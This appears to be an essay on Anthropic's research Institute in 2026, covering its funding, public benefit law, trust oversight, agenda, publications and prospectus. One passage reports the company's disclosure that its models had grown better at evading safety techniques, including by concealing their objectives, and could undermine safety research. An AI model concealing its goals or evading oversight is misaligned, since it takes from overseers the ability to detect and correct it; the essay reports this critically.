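Clark was right that Anthropic could afford the research, though his confidence looked bold in March, when the company was telling courts that it might lose billions. By August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash on hand in October at $131 billion. A research group that began with about 30 people is a small expense by comparison. The danger is that Anthropic might cut the group's funding because it dislikes the results, and Clark's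 assurance that he had "no concerns" about money does not protect against that.

If safety research is a profit center, Anthropic has a reason to keep paying for it, but also a reason to prefer studies that make customers trust the company more. Clark could fairly reply that nobody trusts a company that publishes only good news. That argument is strongest for bad news that outsiders would eventually discover, and much weaker for the facts the Institute exists to publish, which only Anthropic can know.

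Allocating computing power weekly has some advantages over giving the Institute a fixed share, which could go to waste because a small group may need a great deal one week and almost none the next. But a study of emotional dependence on Claude might need computing power in the same week as a new product. Someone at Anthropic would then decide which is more important, and if the study had to wait, nobody outside the company would know. Clark's expectation that no conflicts will arise would be easier to believe if Anthropic reserved a minimum amount of computing power for the Institute.

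Clark's assurance about unflattering results rests on the founders' values and his agreement with Amodei. They may well mean it, but the assurance depends on their judgment under pressure and may not bind their successors.

Anthropic couldn't sensibly promise to publish everything, since some findings would expose customers' private data or explain how to exploit unfixed security flaws. But it could announce studies when they begin, so outsiders would notice if one was never published.

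A study of self-improving AI would test the Institute's independence better than most studies would. Mowshowitz described recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan, based on what the company told investors. The Institute's agenda includes the questions of how people could slow it down and who should have the power to do so. If the Institute's researchers concluded that AI companies should slow down now, they would be arguing against the business plan of the company that pays them.

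### What public benefit status requires

Clark mentioned to Field that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines this as a for-profit company that names a public benefit in its founding documents. Its directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. In its October filing, Anthropic described its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

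The directors have a lot of freedom in striking this balance. They satisfy the law if their decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could probably meet that standard either by publishing a damaging study because humanity needs to know, or by withholding it because the lost business would help a less careful rival.

Very few people could challenge the decision. A company's public benefit purpose gives its directors no duty to the public, so a worker who might have retrained after reading a suppressed forecast could not sue under this law. Only stockholders can enforce the balancing requirement, and in a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a forum post from March, puts Anthropic's February value at $380 billion, so a 2% stake would be worth about $7.6 billion. In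 a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. Going public therefore makes lawsuits much easier, though the stockholders who sue may care more about profits than candid research.

The law also requires the company to report, at least every two years, on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The report must include objectives, standards, facts and an assessment, but the board sets the objectives and standards. The company has to give the report only to its stockholders. It does not have to publish the report or have an outsider certify its performance unless its charter or bylaws require it to.

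Public benefit status helps a board that wants to be open. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who used the sale of Twitter as an example. Directors of an ordinary company may feel bound to accept a very high bid from a buyer they distrust, while those of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price. Similarly, Anthropic's directors could defend publishing a study that hurt sales. The law permits the openness Clark promised but does not require it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the same reporter that the real test comes if the public benefit "becomes costly".

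### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the closest thing the Institute has to outside supervision. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. Anthropic wrote the Institute's agenda with the Trust and expects the Institute's work to become an important source of information for it. Findings unwelcome to the company could therefore reach people who have power over it and wouldn't lose money if the findings hurt its value.

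The agenda doesn't say that the trustees can order a study or publish one that Anthropic wants to keep private. The Trust looked to Mowshowitz like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and he noted that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If he is right, the trustees can help the Institute only as long as the founders, including Clark, and the staff don't unite against them.

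Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) questioned the trustees' independence. One of the four runs a leading national security think tank, which the magazine took as a sign that the security establishment already had "a seat at the table". Hegseth made almost the opposite complaint, that Anthropic was hostile to the military. A trustee's job doesn't show how they vote, and whatever influence the establishment had did not prevent the blacklisting. Still, the concern is fair because the trustees will receive the Institute's research on surveillance.

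Moving the Institute out of Anthropic would not necessarily make it independent. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported in September that allies of the company were backing outside organizations that warn about AI. In March, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* had raised the concern that Anthropic's own people would soon be funding the groups meant to oversee companies like it. A separate institute that depended on the same money would have much the same conflict of interest, and the conflict would be harder for readers to see.

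## What the Institute did after its launch

On March 18, a week after the launch, Anthropic published a study of what nearly 81,000 Claude users wanted from AI. Collecting and analyzing that many answers in many languages almost certainly took longer than a week, so the researchers must have begun before their team joined the Institute. Several of the Institute's other visible results also come from teams or programs that predate it, which makes it hard to tell what Anthropic gained by creating it.

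The Institute's record from March to December is still a useful check on its stated purpose of studying powerful AI and reporting candidly on it. If its researchers had spent those months drafting laws or praising Claude, that purpose would look false. But their later work can't show why Anthropic announced the Institute on March 11. A company could rush out an institute to distract people from a lawsuit and then let its researchers do honest work, or it could plan one carefully for a year and lose interest after the launch.

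### The research agenda

Anthropic published the Institute's agenda on May 7. The four areas were familiar from the launch-day job advert, but the individual questions give a better idea of what the researchers wanted to do:

- Economic diffusion is about who gets access to AI and who profits from it. Anthropic asks what happens to industry if three people can do work that used to need 300, and how anyone becomes an expert if AI takes over the junior jobs in which professionals learn.
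- Threats and resilience includes the question of whether defenses can keep up when AI improves within months but regulators and insurers take years to respond.
- AI systems in the wild is about how people and AI affect each other. One question is what happens to a society's beliefs when much of the population consults the same few models. Another is whether the law on abandoned ships could help with AI agents that run without human oversight.
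- AI-driven R&D covers the use of AI in research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic wants to measure how much AI speeds up this work, and to design a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

Anthropic also promised to publish more about how AI tools had sped up its own work, and about which parts of society most need protection from AI-enabled threats. It planned a monthly survey of how people see AI affecting their jobs.

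Outsiders can check these promises only loosely. The survey is the only one with a schedule, and Anthropic called the agenda "living" and expected to revise it. If a question still has no answer in 2027, outsiders won't know whether the researchers dropped it, are still working on it, or found something the company disliked.

The company wrote that the Institute would also "shape the decisions Anthropic makes". Its example was research on cyber threats that feeds into Project Glasswing, a security initiative, and changes how the company releases its technology. Such influence could matter more than any publication, but it is much harder for outsiders to see. The Frontier Red Team was already researching cyber threats before the Institute existed, so the example doesn't show that the Institute made a difference.

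### Which publications belong to the Institute

In June, Anthropic described the four areas and invited job applications on the Institute's web page, but listed no publications there. Readers have to look at the Institute's teams and Clark's statements to find out what it has produced.

| Work | Date in 2026 | Who produced it | Finding or content | Under way before the launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
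| Study of AI agents' autonomy | February | Societal Impacts | When and why workers let agents act without supervision | Yes, already published |
| Study of nearly 81,000 Claude users | March 18 | Societal Impacts | Many wanted more time for life outside work | Almost certainly |
| Research agenda | May 7 | The Institute, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust and other staff | Questions in four areas | Unknown |
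| Research on recursive self-improvement | Clark discussed it on June 17 | The Institute, according to Clark | Anthropic's engineers were writing about eight times as much code as in 2021–2024 | Clark traced the idea to his return in February |
| Agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund | July 22 | Economic Research | Priorities for $200 million of outside research | Anthropic's Economic Futures Program dates from 2025 |

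Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* team page presents the 81,000-user study as the team's work and calls it the largest and most multilingual qualitative study of its kind. The team asked people how they used AI, what they hoped it would make possible and what they feared it might do. It also released a dataset for outside researchers who study how people use Claude. This partly answers the complaint that nobody outside the company can check its research, although Anthropic still chooses what the dataset includes.

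Societal Impacts is part of the Institute, so the study is formally the Institute's, but the team would probably have published it without the Institute. The team also describes its purpose a little differently from the Institute. It publishes what it learns and also uses it "to improve our models and products", so the same study can serve the public and help develop Claude.

The research on recursive self-improvement can more reasonably be credited to the Institute, because Clark described it as the Institute's work and it uses internal records that only Anthropic has. The agenda and the four-month fellowships for outside researchers are also new. On this evidence, the Institute has added a direction and some new projects to research that was mostly already under way. Anthropic was open about this, naming the three existing teams in its launch post.

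The links on the agenda page don't reliably show what else the Institute wrote. Under "related content", Anthropic links to a review of the evidence on worker retraining by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic. It also links to a post on how groups of AI agents can fail in unexpected ways. Both fit the Institute's subjects, but the list also includes a post on using Claude to design proteins, which doesn't.

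Anthropic has treated some of this research as the achievement of the whole company. In the foreword to its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that "we asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries" what they wanted. The sentence does not name the team that asked them.

### Military use, surveillance and government power

None of the works in the table is mainly about military AI, government surveillance or the government's power over AI companies. If Anthropic created the Institute to continue its argument with the Pentagon, these works do that very indirectly.

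The agenda comes closer to these subjects than the publications do. It includes a few questions on surveillance, repression and military command, and a more general one about how AI will "change the character of human conflict". It also includes a question about whether large firms will have more reason to watch their workers systematically, which concerns surveillance by employers, not the government.

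Anthropic also asks what kind of hotline an AI crisis would require, as the American president had a direct line to the Kremlin for nuclear crises during the Cold War. It suggests that an AI hotline might connect a company with a state. Another question is who should have the power to slow down an intelligence explosion, and Anthropic names governments and companies as candidates.

The agenda doesn't mention the Pentagon dispute, though a dispute over who controls a powerful model would be an obvious case study for both questions. As with the launch post, the omission isn't strong evidence of anything, since Anthropic or its lawyers may have wanted to keep its research separate from the lawsuits.

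#### James Baker's appointment

In May, Anthropic hired James Baker, who had led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 2015 until the Trump administration temporarily closed it in 2025. The office makes long-range forecasts about military competition. Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that Baker would be "strategist-in-residence" and lead analysis of how AI was affecting US institutions and competition with China. He said the country had "a tight time window to adapt".

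It is unclear whether Baker works in the Institute. Defense One described him as joining Anthropic. *Jim Baker*, his profile at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, lists his fellowship there and a post "at Anthropic". He works on the "civilizational implications" of powerful AI, which sounds like the Institute's subject. But competition with China is also one of the Public Policy team's main concerns, so he could just as easily belong to that team or report to someone else.

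Anthropic may have hired Baker to help it understand or repair relations with the Pentagon, though he would be a slightly odd choice for that because the same administration had shut his office. He was also an experienced strategist who had recently lost his job, which is reason enough to hire him. Neither description of his work mentions contract terms, autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Even if he works in the Institute, he was appointed two months after the launch, so his appointment is weak evidence about why Anthropic launched it.

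### Results awkward for Anthropic

Alarming results can also benefit the company that publishes them. Clark's figure on engineers' code may worry someone who fears that AI will soon improve itself without human control, but it is also a very good advertisement for Claude as a programming tool. A better test of candor would be a finding that made customers less willing to buy Claude, or regulators less willing to trust Anthropic in particular.

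The 81,000-user study could have produced such findings because it asked people about their fears. But it reached only people who already used Claude and accepted an invitation to take part. That left out people who avoid AI, and probably most of those who had tried Claude and quit because they disliked it. The answers are useful evidence of what willing users think, but they are probably more favorable to Anthropic than the general public's would be.

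In the foreword to the Public Benefit Report, Daniela Amodei used some of the happier answers. A lawyer in India who had been afraid of Shakespeare's prose began reading *Hamlet*, and a worker in Colombia had time to cook with their mother. There is no reason to doubt these stories, but they show how easily research on users can become publicity, whatever the researchers intended.

The report is a modest point in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic published it, which Delaware law doesn't by itself require, promised a new one every year, and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust space for a closing commentary. But the company chose the five goals it assessed itself against, one of which is that AI "strengthens democracy and global stability".

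In October, Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its share sale that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It warned that its ability to measure how well the models share its intentions "may decline as a result". It also warned that Claude increasingly does the company's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

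These dangers fall within the Institute's fourth area, but Anthropic disclosed them in a document that securities law requires. Companies can face expensive lawsuits for hiding serious risks from investors, but they usually face no penalty for delaying an embarrassing study. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Institute had existed for only seven months and Anthropic's safety teams publish separately. But so far the Institute has not clearly released a finding that hurt the company, and Anthropic is not known to have suppressed one.

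### The Institute's growth

If the Institute's staff doubled every year, as Clark predicted, it would grow from about 30 people at the launch to about 60 by March 2027. With steady growth, it would reach about 50 by early December 2026.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a later headcount, so outsiders can't tell whether the Institute is growing as planned. It has tried to expand. It advertised for analysts on the day of the launch, was still inviting applications in June, and offers paid four-month fellowships, although fellows are not permanent staff.

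A larger headcount would not necessarily mean that the Institute had become more important within Anthropic. The Institute began as a regrouping of existing teams, and Anthropic could double it again by moving another team into it without hiring anyone. The company is also expanding quickly. If the Institute doubled while the rest of Anthropic tripled, it would make up a smaller share of the company.

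### Lobbying and political giving

Anthropic spent a record $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026. The money paid for the kind of work done by the Public Policy team, not the Institute. The quarter was more than two-thirds over when the Institute launched on March 11, so the figure shows very little about what changed afterward. Clark, who heads the Institute, was responsible for much of that quarter's lobbying because he ran Public Policy for most of it.

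Anthropic also makes political donations, including one to Public First Action, an advocacy group. In a post about that donation, Anthropic called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and the equipment that makes them, and for action against foreign companies that copy American models. It described the donation as a way of "trying to raise the salience" of the debate. The Institute has no stated role in the donation.

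The separation is less clear in the company's use of research. Anthropic supported its case for export controls by citing its own analysis, *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*. A critic would expect a political campaign to use research from inside an AI company in this way. The post does not attribute the analysis to the Institute, but once the Institute published a study, anyone at Anthropic could use it in the same way, as could the company's opponents.

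Anthropic also filed the Institute's agenda under "Policy" on its website, though that may only have been a web editor's decision. The agenda says the Institute wants to help governments make better decisions, and the Institute's own page says it aims to "understand and shape" the consequences of powerful AI. An organization with those aims will always be fairly close to politics. The Institute has kept apart from lobbying only in that another team does it, and no public rule limits what the two teams may ask of each other.

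### The share prospectus

Anthropic had to describe the blacklisting to investors in its prospectus, which Reuters saw on October 2 and the company made public on October 26. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the Reuters story in Business Standard, reports that the company mentioned the president's order and the designation and said it might suffer "material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result. The company also warned of "significant reputational harm" whatever the final outcome. Nolan added that customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts.

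Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses high in court. A company selling shares would like its losses to sound small, but it gets into trouble later if it leaves them out. Seven months after the lawsuits began, Anthropic still thought the damage could be material, but its statement gave no amount.

By October, Anthropic had had another serious dispute with Washington. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions. This disruption reached more customers than the Pentagon's designation, which had mainly affected military business.

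The prospectus is relevant to the theory that Anthropic warns about AI because warnings are good for its image. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quoted the company's warning to investors that its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". If so, publishing more about the dangers of AI through the Institute could hurt the business as well as earn trust. When The Verge asked Clark about money in March, he stressed only the trust.

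On the cover pages, Anthropic explains its public benefit purpose, the Trust and the founders' voting power, but mentions neither the Institute nor the blacklisting. The Reuters story about government risks doesn't mention the Institute either. The Institute's absence is unsurprising, since it is a small research group with no power over the company. The Trust elects most of the board, so investors need to know about it before they buy.

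### The Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, Anthropic announced a much larger public benefit project, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to charities or give money directly to groups such as workers who lose out because of AI.

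Nothing in Anthropic's description of how the fund works connects it with the Institute or with Clark, even though he took the title of Head of Public Benefit when he moved to the Institute. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) called it "a new entity within the company".

Anthropic set up the fund separately for spending that the business has no commercial reason to make. The company wrote that it keeps activities in-house when they have both a public benefit and "for-profit value", and gave safety research as an example. Clark had said that research of this kind makes businesses trust Anthropic, so by that reasoning the Institute should stay in the company.

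The Institute and the Public Benefit Fund share an interest in jobs. Anthropic cited the labor market as a problem the fund might address, and noted that it had already committed $200 million to studying and dealing with it. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says this money will support outside research on helping workers through the changes and sharing the gains from AI. The Institute's economists could identify a problem that the Public Benefit Fund later pays to relieve, which would be sensible, but Anthropic has not announced such an arrangement.

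Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. It could easily make a similar promise about the Institute's budget, since the Public Policy team already does that work.

### Later coverage of Clark and the Institute

Journalists who interviewed Clark in the months after the launch kept asking him about the government. Thompson raised the talks with the Pentagon in March, and Weisenthal asked about partisanship in June. A May story in Defense One about a former Pentagon official described Anthropic as "amid a six-month withdrawal from federal service".

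Some later stories focused on other subjects. Axios built its May report on the agenda around AI that improves itself. By November, Clark's wealth was in the news. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, estimated his fortune at $23.3 billion after the company listed its shares. The headline was about his wealth and his pledge to donate 80% of it, which Lake noted he can revoke.

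Clark's shares may also affect the Institute's candor. If an unwelcome study lowered Anthropic's share price by a tenth, Clark, who heads the Institute, would lose more than $2 billion on paper. If he keeps his pledge, he would personally bear much less of that loss, and his charities would bear the rest.

A handful of stories can't establish a trend, but these suggest that the Pentagon has remained more prominent in coverage of Anthropic than in coverage of the Institute. Nolan picked it out as one of the main risks in a prospectus of roughly 300 pages. In November, Barbara Ortutay of the Associated Press wrote about a different conflict, between the company's public benefit promises and the pressure to deliver profits once it went public.
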